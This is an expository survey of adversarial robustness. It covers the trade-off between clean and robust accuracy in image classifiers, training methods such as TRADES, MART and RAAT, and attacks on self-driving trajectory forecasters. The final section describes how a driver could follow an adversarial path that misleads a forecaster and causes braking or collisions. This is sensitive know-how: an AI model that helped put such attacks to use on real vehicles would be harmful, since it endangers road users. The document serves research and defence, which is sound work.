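Tsipras and colleagues observed the opposite trend. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues report that, for a weak attacker, theoretical work by Min and colleagues (2020) predicts a gap in clean error that first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. The two observations may therefore come from different parts of the same curve. For an attacker strong enough to change the correct answer, Min and colleagues proved that the gap remains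 even with unlimited data.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data. It mostly studies networks whose scores cannot change faster than their input, so it can prove a lower bound on robust accuracy instead of relying on attacks. It concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that work well on new images.

### Are image classes too close together?

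If images of cats and dogs were less than 2ε apart, an attacker could move both to the same point, and no classifier could label both correctly there. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, therefore measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images from different classes:

| Dataset | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image | Twice the usual budget (2ε) |
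|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |

All the distances exceed 2ε, excluding a few duplicate or very noisy images in Restricted ImageNet and SVHN. The MNIST distances also exceed twice the larger budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

Yang and colleagues then proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier predicts the nearest class. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the prediction stays correct. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on an attacker's change.

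"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" concludes that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent. In its experiments, robust networks did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, narrowed this gap for two robust training methods.

The argument has a serious weakness because the proof requires whole classes to be far apart, including images nobody has collected, but the measurements cover only the images in each dataset. Yang's group acknowledges this and expects close pairs to be rare. However, data from the Tsipras problem would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features and a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, even the closest pair from opposite classes would typically differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, far above the 2ε of 0.12. Yet no classifier for that problem can be both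 very accurate and robust on new examples. Large distances between samples in a space with thousands of dimensions are therefore weak evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists.

People can label images correctly with or without an imperceptible perturbation, which Raghunathan and colleagues give as another reason to think that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. But Tsipras and colleagues note that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. The human example is also weaker for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would mislabel about 10% of attacked images.

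### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019) proposed that a robust and accurate classifier may exist but be more complex than the ones training can choose from. Morris and colleagues describe the supporting result, which concerns linear classifiers on a particular problem. For some positive number γ, every such classifier satisfies

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error must approach 100%.

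A small example shows how this can happen. Four equally likely points lie in a plane at (0, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (2, 0.1) and (3, −0.1), with labels +1, −1, +1 and −1. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.4. A horizontal line at height 0 labels every point correctly, but the attacker can push any of them across it. The same is true of every other straight line that labels all four points correctly.

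The most robust straight line is vertical, at x = 2.5, with +1 on its left. It classifies three of the four points correctly even under attack but mislabels the one at (1, −0.1) even without an attack, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 75%. The trade-off arises here only because the classifier is limited to one straight line. A classifier with three vertical boundaries, at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, gets every point right with or without an attack.

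Limited capacity would explain why the smallest MNIST networks collapsed under PGD training, as described earlier, and why the wider CIFAR-10 network had higher clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues object that deep networks can fit even random labels, so limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation. The objection is only partly convincing, because a network that can memorise a robust solution on its training images may still be too small to learn one that works on new images.

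### Losing accuracy without gaining robustness

The training method can also lower clean accuracy more than necessary. *Robust Alignment* reports an experiment on CIFAR-10 that singled out training images close to the decision boundary. The network labelled these images correctly, but an attack with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size, could make it misclassify them.

Reducing the training perturbations on the boundary images to 0.8/255, or to zero, hardly changed the network's final robustness, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other images badly damaged robustness. Standard PGD training therefore seems to lose some clean accuracy on the boundary images while gaining almost no robustness from them. This part of the loss is avoidable, though the rest may not be.

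### How far does the decision boundary move?

The geometric result of Morris and colleagues bounds how much robust training can change a classifier. It compares two ideal classifiers for a two-class problem. The Bayes classifier predicts the more probable label at every point, so it has the lowest possible clean error. The adversarial classifier has the lowest possible robust error for a budget ε. Both may have boundaries of any shape.

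The adversarial boundary lies within a constant times ε of the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. Cutting ε to a quarter therefore cuts the maximum distance to a quarter for smooth boundaries and to half for boundaries with corners. Examples in the paper indicate that these rates are the best possible.

An earlier bound by Morris and Murray grows with ε to the power 1/(d + 2), where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of ε = 0.01, that factor is 0.9985, so the small budget barely reduces the bound. The corresponding factors in the new bounds are 0.01 for smooth boundaries and 0.1 for boundaries with corners.

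A small shift in the decision boundary lowers clean accuracy only slightly. The two labels are almost equally probable near the Bayes boundary, so predicting the less probable one there adds few errors. Under the theorem's assumptions, the extra clean error grows no faster than the square of the distance the boundary moves.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the accuracy loss for photographs at 8/255, because its constants depend on the data and nobody has computed them for real images. It also assumes that the difference in probability between the labels grows steadily with distance from the boundary, and it describes the best possible adversarial classifier, which training may not find.

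This result is consistent with the Tsipras bound because the two concern different budgets. In the problem with 10,000 weak features, the averaging classifier's accuracy under attack is 97.7% at a budget of 0.01, 84.1% at 0.02 and 50% at 0.03. The severe conflict between accuracy and robustness appears only when the budget is comparable to the mean of the weak features. Morris and colleagues keep the data fixed and let the budget shrink, while Tsipras and colleagues set the budget at twice that mean. The geometric theorem also doesn't cover the Tsipras data, because the strong feature takes only two values.

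### A loss that unlimited data cannot remove

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that clean accuracy can fall even with unlimited data and a complex enough model. The proof concerns linear transformers, which are simplified versions of the networks behind language models. A linear transformer receives labelled examples of a new task along with an input to classify, and adapts to the task without changing its parameters.

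Each task has two classes whose features follow bell curves, and the tasks differ by a random rotation. With enough training tasks and enough examples of the new task, adversarial training reduces the robust error to the lowest level that any classifier, however complex, could reach.

The loss of clean accuracy depends on r, the number of distinct noise levels among the directions that help to separate the classes. If r is 1, clean accuracy doesn't fall. If r is 2 or more, the clean error stays above its minimum by a fixed amount, even with infinitely many tasks and examples.

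The reason is easiest to see when the noise in each feature is independent. Let feature i have mean μᵢ for class +1, mean −μᵢ for the other class, and variance λᵢ. The weights with the lowest clean error are μᵢ/λᵢ, and those with the lowest robust error are μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the budget. If the variances are all equal, adding τ shrinks every weight by the same factor and changes no prediction. If the variances differ, adding τ shrinks the weights of the least noisy features by the largest factor, which lowers clean accuracy.

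Suppose one feature has mean 2 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. They are equally informative on clean data, since each mean is two standard deviations from zero. Weights of 2 and 20 maximize clean accuracy, at 99.8%. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of about 1.02, the best robust weights are 1 and about 0.2, which give a clean accuracy of 97.9% and a robust accuracy of 84.1%. The weights that maximize clean accuracy have a robust accuracy of almost zero. As in the Tsipras problem, the robust classifier must put little weight on a small but reliable signal because the attacker can easily overwhelm it.

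Kumano also tested ordinary six-layer transformers on pairs of image categories absent from their training data. On Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, clean accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop smaller than the standard deviation between runs. These results confirm that clean accuracy can fall in practice but don't identify the cause.

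### Which findings contradict each other?

The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. The proof by Yang and colleagues requires a gap between the classes, whereas the classes overlap in the problems studied by Kumano and by Tsipras and colleagues. Nakkiran's bound applies only to linear classifiers, so it doesn't rule out a better nonlinear one.

For photographs, Tsipras's group suggests that the loss of clean accuracy may be inevitable, while the groups of Yang and Raghunathan expect it to disappear with better methods or enough data. These predictions cannot both be right for a given set of images and a given budget.

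One way to decide between these explanations would be to keep the perturbation budget fixed, increase the amount of data and network size together, and see whether the gap in clean accuracy approaches zero. The remaining 4.6-point gap on CIFAR-10 comes from one network size and one amount of extra data, so it doesn't settle the question. The answer may also depend on the budget, since Min's result predicts no lasting loss when the attacker is weak and a permanent one when the attacker can change the correct answer. At 8/255, CIFAR-10 may mix the two cases, because the attack changes what some images appear to show but leaves most of them recognisable.

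## How can the trade-off be controlled, and what does it cost?

Designers can partly control the loss of clean accuracy, whatever its cause. The simplest way to reduce it is to train with a smaller perturbation budget. Other methods keep the budget fixed and change the training loss, the choice of images to perturb, or how the model makes its final prediction.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues derived the best-known of these methods, TRADES, from the split of robust error described earlier, in which boundary error covers the inputs that a network gets right until an attack carries them across the decision boundary:

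robust error = clean error + boundary error

Neither error has a useful gradient, so TRADES replaces each with a smooth upper bound. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the sign of a score f(x) gives the prediction. Let φ be a loss that falls as its argument grows and is at least 1 at zero. If the network misclassifies an input x with true label y, then y f(x) is zero or negative, so φ(y f(x)) is at least 1. If x is within reach of the boundary, some allowed x′ has a score of zero or of the opposite sign, so f(x) f(x′) is zero or negative and φ(β f(x) f(x′)) is at least 1 for any positive β. The sum of the two terms, using the worst x′ in the second and averaged over inputs, is therefore at least the robust error.

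With more than two classes, β becomes a weight on the second term:

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + β max over δ in S of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. The second measures how much an attack can change the network's prediction, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all labels, where p is a label's probability on the clean input and q is its probability under attack, so it is zero if the attack changes none of these probabilities.

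A two-class example shows what β does. Network A is more confident than network B on a clean image, but the attack brings both down to the same point:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label, clean image | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the correct label, attacked image | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss in standard PGD training | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| TRADES loss, β = 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
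| TRADES loss, β = 6 | 1.38 | 0.63 |

The two networks have the same loss under standard PGD training. Under TRADES, the confident network has the lower loss at β = 1, and the steadier one has the lower loss at β = 6.

In the inner maximisation, TRADES also looks for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, regardless of the label, whereas standard PGD training looks for the one with the highest loss on the correct label. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat, the standard attack pushes the image further from "dog". The TRADES attack pushes it away from "cat", perhaps towards the right answer, and the second term then trains the network to resist that change. However, because the second term doesn't need labels, it can use unlabelled images.

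The search also can't start at the clean image. The two predictions are identical there, so the difference between them is at its minimum and has zero gradient. PGD would never move from that point, so Zhang and colleagues first add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

### How much robustness does a larger β buy?

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with points on a line divided into intervals of width ε, whose labels alternate. A classifier that labels every interval correctly has a clean error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push any point into the next interval. If a classifier always answers "positive", its clean and robust errors are both 50%. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as β approaches zero and towards the second as β grows.

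On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 with a budget of about 8/255 and several values of β:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Going from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3. Going from 3 to 5 raises robust accuracy by only 1.0 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2% over the same range.

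With β = 6 and a wider network, TRADES reached 56.6% under PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. This comparison makes TRADES look better than it is, because AutoAttack later lowered its score to 53.1% and some of the remaining lead may come from details of training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that the TRADES code differed from a later PGD implementation in its penalty on large weights, its random start and its handling of batch normalisation during the attack.

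*Robust Alignment* compares the two methods more fairly, because it retrained both in one framework and used AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, TRADES gained 0.9 points of robust accuracy over PGD training and lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy. With a WideResNet-28-10, it gained 0.9 and lost 2.1. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 had slightly lower robust and clean accuracy with TRADES than with PGD training. One possible reason, from *THAT* (2021), is that labels with almost no probability can account for most of the KL term when there are many classes.

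β is therefore a real control, but most of its useful range lies at small values, and TRADES is only a modest improvement on well-run PGD training.

### Mixing clean and attacked images

In an older approach, Kurakin and colleagues trained on clean and attacked images together, using a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss under attack. In the two-network example, network A has the lower combined loss under every such mixture, because the networks' losses under attack are equal and A's loss on the clean image is lower. Unlike TRADES, a mixture doesn't directly penalise a change in confidence.

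Zhang and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 and measured 85.3% clean accuracy and 45.9% accuracy under PGD. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% and 47.0%, so the mixture didn't improve even clean accuracy. This is weak evidence against mixing in general, because it comes from a single setting and the two networks were trained with different code.

### Weighting misclassified images

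Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked which training images matter for robustness. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network against PGD, then selected the 13% of training images it misclassified without an attack and an equal number it classified correctly. They retrained the network several times, treating one group differently each time.

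Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed cut robust accuracy sharply, while leaving the correctly classified ones unperturbed had little effect. Replacing PGD with FGSM on the misclassified images made almost no difference, but adding a KL penalty to their loss helped considerably. So these images need to be attacked, but a weak attack is enough, and the loss used on them matters more than the strength of the attack.

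Their method, MART, uses the standard PGD attack and the loss

−log p_y(x + δ) − log(1 − max p_k(x + δ)) + λ (1 − p_y(x)) KL

where p_y is the probability of the correct label, the maximum is over the wrong labels k, and λ is a fixed weight. The second term penalises confidence in the strongest wrong label. The factor 1 − p_y(x) concentrates the KL penalty on images that the network gets wrong. An image whose correct label has a probability of 0.2 gets eight times the weight of one with 0.9.

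On CIFAR-10, MART improved the trade-off when tested with 20 steps of PGD, but not when tested with AutoAttack, a stronger attack. It raised accuracy under PGD from 47.6% to 55.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.4% to 83.1%. In the experiments of *Robust Alignment*, however, the MART network scored 46.7% under AutoAttack, the same as plain PGD training, and its clean accuracy was five points lower. The result was similar on the wider network.

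MART did better in fine-tuning. When Wang, Ding and Wang fine-tuned all the weights of a large vision transformer, MART reached 44.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.2% for the standard loss. Clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 75.9%, a loss of about two and a half points for each point of robustness gained.

### A separate budget for each image

*MMA Training* sets each image's budget from its margin, the distance to the decision boundary, instead of using one budget for all images. It trains on misclassified images without perturbing them, which the MART experiments suggest is risky. The scores that *Robust Alignment* collected are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, MMA has a clean accuracy of 85.5% but only 37.2% under AutoAttack, while PGD training with averaged weights has 83.5% and 49.9%.

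*Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) replaces the fixed limit with a penalty on perturbation size. The attack then makes large changes to images the network confidently classifies correctly and almost none to images it confidently gets wrong.

Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, choose the budget based on the perturbation's direction. Their method, TART, assumes that realistic images form a curved surface in the space of possible pixel values. Moving an image along this surface gives another plausible image, while moving it at right angles to the surface gives one unlike any in the data. They argue that training on these unrealistic images distorts the decision boundary for little benefit.

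1. Before training, an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, learns an approximation of the surface.
2. Small changes to the compressed form of each training image show which directions run along the surface at that point.
3. During training, PGD attacks each image with the full budget, and TART measures how much of the perturbation runs along the surface.
4. The half of the batch with the largest such parts keeps its perturbations. The other half goes into training unaltered.

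On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.5%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 35.9% to 36.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 3.3 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Training took 24% longer.

Since half of every batch is clean, some of the gain could come from the clean images alone. Yi and colleagues tested the role of direction on synthetic data, where they knew the surface exactly. Reversing the rule lowered both accuracies in every setting, so the choice of images matters there. The CIFAR-10 baseline is also weak, more than ten points below ordinary PGD training in other work. TART computes the surface directions in advance, so it can't use random crops and flips of the training images. The baseline didn't use them either, and it is unclear whether the gain would hold against one that did.

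### Combining a standard and a robust network

Another option is to keep two networks and average their probabilities, with weight w on the robust one. Suppose the correct answer is "cat":

| | Standard network | Robust network | Average, w = 0.5 | Average, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Attacked image | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

The figures are the probabilities of "cat", with "dog" as the only alternative. At w = 0.5, the standard network corrects the robust network's mistake on the clean image but makes the average wrong on the attacked image. At w = 0.8, the average is right on both images. This works only because the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on a clean image.

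MixedNUTS, which Bai and colleagues published in 2024, also combines two trained networks but first transforms their scores nonlinearly. It needs no further training, but every prediction requires running both networks. According to Bunzel, its clean accuracy of 95.2% is the highest of any robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench for perturbations of up to 8/255.

### Can one method improve both accuracies?

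*Robust Alignment* and the sparse fine-tuning paper by Wang, Ding and Wang, both from 2026, used AutoAttack and claim gains in both clean and robust accuracy. The size of the gains depends on the comparison.

The training method in *Robust Alignment*, called RAAT, builds on the finding that images near the decision boundary contribute little to robustness. It gives those images a smaller, fixed perturbation. It also adds a consistency penalty:

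1. Make two versions of a training image, for example by cropping it differently.
2. Attack each version separately.
3. Blend the two attacked versions, say half and half.
4. Penalise the network if its prediction on the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions on the two unattacked versions.

If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on one clean version and 0.7 on the other, the target for an equal blend of the two is 0.8. Standard training would use a target of 1 everywhere. The aim is to let the network's response change gradually under perturbation as long as the label stays the same.

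A second version, RAAT++, uses a more elaborate loss related to MART's. The closest earlier method, from *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), asks the network to give matching predictions on two attacked versions of an image without blending them. The table shows averages over three runs on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack |
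|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.9% | 46.7% | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| Consistency regularization | 83.4% | 47.7% | 86.9% | 50.8% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% | 87.5% | 51.8% |
| RAAT++ | 79.7% | 47.5% | 82.8% | 52.1% |

RAAT improves both clean and robust accuracy over PGD training on the smaller network, but only robust accuracy on the larger one. On the ResNet-18, it beats consistency regularization by about 0.2 to 0.3 points, which is no more than the variation between runs. RAAT++ loses clean accuracy on both networks.

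*Robust Alignment* also added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger recent method that already averages the weights. On another small network, the combination reached 82.8% clean accuracy and 51.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, both higher than ReBAT alone. PGD training with averaged weights, a simpler method, had higher clean accuracy (83.5%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (49.9%).

Freezing most of a pretrained network's weights did not protect clean accuracy in tests of sparse fine-tuning (SAFT), which is based on the idea that robustness depends on only about 5% of the weights. On the 85-million-parameter transformer described earlier, SAFT's clean accuracy was 2.5 points below that of full adversarial fine-tuning, with about the same robustness, though it beat LoRA on both measures. On the two other transformers, it lost between four and five points of clean accuracy. When Wang, Ding and Wang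 raised the share of trainable weights in the 85-million-parameter network from 1% to 7%, clean accuracy rose only from 81.5% to 82.7%, still below the 85.0% from training all of them. The frozen weights seem to limit how well the network can fit clean images while it adapts to attacks.

Combining SAFT with TRADES came closest to avoiding a loss of robust accuracy. Clean accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 86.2% for full fine-tuning with TRADES, and robust accuracy was 0.3 points lower. Wang, Ding and Wang acknowledge that SAFT doesn't eliminate the trade-off. The pretrained network had 96.3% clean accuracy, so even the best of these versions is more than nine points less accurate on clean data.

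### The cost relative to ordinary networks

The main results of *Robust Alignment* compare adversarially trained networks only with each other, not with an ordinary network. Bunzel argues that this is the usual practice and that it hides how much accuracy is lost in making a network robust. A clean accuracy of 84% might mean a loss of 2 points or of 10, depending on what ordinary training would have achieved.

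Bunzel's VanillaBench, from July 2026, calculates the loss for 186 robust networks on RobustBench. It subtracts an ordinary network's clean accuracy from the robust network's. The reference may be the best published ordinary network, a typical one, the best from the same year, or one with the same architecture. The table gives average gaps in percentage points, and its last column includes only networks for which Bunzel found an exact architectural match:

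| Task and budget | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

Comparing a robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often have newer designs and far more training data. The ImageNet reference, for example, is CoCa, which was trained on billions of web images. Still, no robust network in the benchmark matches the accuracy of the best ordinary one, and the ten most robust on ImageNet average 13.1 points below it.

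Only 90 of the 186 networks have an exact match. For another 94, Bunzel substitutes a related architecture, which widens the average gap on CIFAR-100 to 17.5 points. That figure is probably wrong. One WideResNet-70-16 has a clean accuracy of 75.1% and a listed gap of 20.2 points, which implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.3%. That is exactly the substitute network's score on CIFAR-10, whereas the benchmark lists 80.8% for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100.

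An error in the other direction is also likely. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks had extra training data, which most of their ordinary counterparts lacked. Extra data raises clean accuracy in ordinary training too, so the matched gap may understate how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

Bunzel recommends that every paper on robustness report the gap to an ordinary network. The case for this is strong, though VanillaBench doesn't count how many papers omit it. Several papers, including those on TART and SAFT, do include an ordinary network. Training an ordinary network with the same architecture and data takes a fraction of the computation that the robust network needs, and it would remove the need for substitutes.

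### What a user has to decide

Bunzel compares the lost accuracy to an insurance premium. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur and how harmful each kind of error is.

The wide CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues make a convenient example. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 42.3. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker alters, and suppose that an error under attack costs r times as much as an ordinary one. Adversarial training reduces the total cost if

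42.3 × q × r > 7.9 × (1 − q)

If all errors are equally harmful, more than 16% of inputs would have to be attacks for the gain in robustness to outweigh the loss in accuracy. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.19%. Attacks on a photo-sorting service are probably rarer than the first threshold, while those on a filter for prohibited images could easily exceed the second.

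The same calculation helps to set β in TRADES. If errors on clean and attacked inputs are equally harmful, raising β from 0.1 to 1 is worthwhile once more than 19% of inputs are attacked, but raising it from 3 to 5 is worthwhile only above 68%. Ranking methods by the plain average of clean and robust accuracy, as *Robust Alignment* does, amounts to assuming that both kinds of error are equally harmful and that half of all inputs are attacked.

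The user has to choose the budget first, because the accuracies in this calculation apply only to attackers who stay within it. Setting it higher than attackers can reach wastes clean accuracy, and setting it lower may leave little protection. The share of inputs that are attacks is harder to estimate, since it can change once attackers learn that a system is easy to fool. A user who can't estimate it can instead calculate how common attacks would have to be to justify the lost accuracy.

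## How are trajectory forecasters attacked?

An attacker who drives so as to mislead a self-driving car can change their path only as far as the lane and their own vehicle allow. This is a more natural limit than the perturbation budget for an image classifier, which is partly a matter of convention because nobody can say exactly how far an attacker could alter a photograph.

### What a forecaster predicts

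A trajectory forecaster uses the recent positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, often with a map of the lanes, to predict where they will go in the next few seconds. A self-driving car's planning software uses these predictions to choose the car's path and speed, and the process repeats at short intervals. On nuScenes, a widely used city driving dataset, the forecaster usually takes four recent positions of each road user, half a second apart, and predicts the next twelve, which cover six seconds.

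A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, so many forecasters return several possible paths. Researchers score them in several ways:

- The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between predicted and true positions, averaged over the whole path. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end. If a forecast is off by 0.5, 1 and 3 metres at three successive moments, its ADE is 1.5 m and its FDE is 3 m.
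- Best-of-K scoring counts only the closest of K predicted paths. If six paths have ADEs of 0.5, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 m, the best-of-6 ADE is 0.5 m, although the average is 4.25 m.
- The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the K paths stays close enough to the true one, commonly within 2 m.
- The off-road rate is the share of predicted paths that leave the drivable area of the map.

Best-of-K scoring counts only the most accurate of a forecaster's K predicted paths. It therefore doesn't penalise a forecaster for including a turn that never happens, but it also ignores bad predictions that the planner might act on. An attack raises the best-of-K error only if none of the predicted paths is as accurate as the best one was before the attack. Studies of attacks differ in whether they score the best path, the most probable one or the average, so their errors in metres are rarely comparable.

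### A driver as the attacker

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who drives near the self-driving car. The car's sensors record the attacker's true positions, but the attacker follows a slightly unusual path, calculated to make the forecaster mispredict the attacker's next movements. For example, a driver in the neighbouring lane goes straight on, but small movements make the forecaster predict a lane change. The self-driving car then brakes unnecessarily, which could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway.

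This attack is hard to carry out because the attacker needs a copy of the forecaster, or at least a way to query it, and must guess how the surrounding traffic will move and then follow the calculated path precisely. Even so, the search can reveal plausible driving that the forecaster handles badly.

The inner maximisation becomes

max over δ in S of D(f(X + δ), Y)

Here X is the attacker's past path, δ shifts its positions, and f returns the forecast, given the other road users and the map. Y is the future path in the recorded data and serves as the label. D is a distance such as ADE. Because there is no decision boundary to cross, an attack can succeed to varying degrees, and results are given in metres of error instead of accuracy.

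Zhang and colleagues let the attack move each position by up to 1 m. In their data, lanes are about 3.7 m wide and cars about 1.7 m, so a car in the middle of its lane has 1 m of room on each side.

An attacker who can change four past positions controls only eight coordinates, so the attack can't add up thousands of tiny changes as it can on an image. It also needs gradients less. Zhang and colleagues tried a search that uses only the forecaster's output and moves a group of candidate paths towards the best ones found so far. It did about as well as PGD. *DTP-Attack* (2026) also works without gradients or knowledge of the model's internals.

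A vehicle must also be able to drive the altered path, and limiting how far each position can move doesn't ensure this. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and the data record its position every tenth of a second. Moving one position forward by 10 cm makes the speed appear to rise to 11 m/s and then drop to 9 m/s a tenth of a second later. This drop is a deceleration of 20 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can manage.

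### Limits taken from the data

Zhang and colleagues used the test data to set physical limits, allowing speeds, accelerations and changes in acceleration within three standard deviations of the average. If any part of the altered path broke a limit, they shrank the whole perturbation until the path was within the limits.

They tested three forecasters on three datasets, with 100 scenarios from each dataset. The attack raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average, but the effect varied widely. ADE rose from 1.97 to 7.14 m for the forecaster GRIP++ on city traffic from the Apolloscape dataset, but only from 5.44 to 7.05 m for the forecaster FQA on highway traffic.

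On Apolloscape, the attack raised ADE by an average of 239%. With the budget reduced from 1 m to 0.2 m, ADE still rose by 86%. Misleading every forecast over three seconds was harder than misleading one, because the same path has to work throughout, and the average rise was 142%.

In one scenario, altering a path by at most 0.5 m made GRIP++ predict a lane change that did not happen. The predicted path erred to the left by 1.27 m on average, compared with 0.18 m before the change. Under the planning rules of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the self-driving car would then have braked at 12 m/s², which exceeds the software's limit for normal driving.

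### Attacks through acceleration and steering

*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) argued that these limits were too loose. Positions recorded every half second give poor estimates of acceleration. Some estimates in nuScenes exceed 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches about 10 m/s².

Their attack, AdvDO, changes the driver's actions instead of the positions. It uses a bicycle model, a simple description of how a vehicle moves. Given the position (x, y), speed v and heading φ at one moment, the model computes the next from the acceleration a and the curvature κ, which is one divided by the turning radius:

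v ← v + a Δt
φ ← φ + v κ Δt
x ← x + v cos(φ) Δt
y ← y + v sin(φ) Δt

Each right-hand side uses the old values, and Δt is the time between moments. The attack then works as follows:

1. Find a smooth, drivable path through the recorded positions, along with the acceleration and curvature at each moment.
2. Compute the gradient of the forecast error with respect to those accelerations and curvatures, and take a step that raises the error. Penalties discourage paths that stray more than 1 m from the original, come close to other vehicles or exceed physical limits.
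3. Clip the accelerations and curvatures to what a vehicle can do.
4. Recompute the positions with the bicycle model, and repeat steps 2 to 4.

Cao and colleagues compared the attacks on AgentFormer, a forecaster that uses a map, in 150 nuScenes scenes:

| Attack | ADE | FDE | Miss rate | Off-road rate | Paths that break the curvature limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m | 3.81 m | 28.2% | 4.7% | 0% |
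| Zhang and colleagues | 2.34 m | 4.78 m | 34.3% | 6.6% | 10% |
| The same, with realistic limits | 1.88 m | 3.89 m | 29.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| AdvDO, current state fixed | 2.23 m | 4.54 m | 34.5% | 6.3% | 0% |
| AdvDO | 3.39 m | 5.75 m | 44.0% | 10.4% | 0% |

With realistic limits, the earlier attack hardly raised the error. AdvDO raised ADE by 1.56 m within the same limits, so the forecaster was still vulnerable and the earlier search was too weak to show it. One likely reason is that the earlier attack shrinks the whole perturbation when a single position breaks the limits, which also discards allowed changes. The earlier attack also ran for 30 steps in this comparison, rather than the 100 that Zhang and colleagues had used.

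Five licensed drivers looked at 50 of the altered paths and on average judged only about two to break traffic rules.

Cao and colleagues then connected the forecasts to two planners, a rule-based one that kept the car in the middle of the lane and a flexible one that allowed a wider choice of paths. When the car followed a six-second plan without replanning, it crashed in 26 of 150 scenes under the rule-based planner and in 10 under the flexible one. Replanning every half second reduced the collisions to 12 and 7. Under the flexible planner, the car also left the road in 43 scenes without replanning and in 23 with it.

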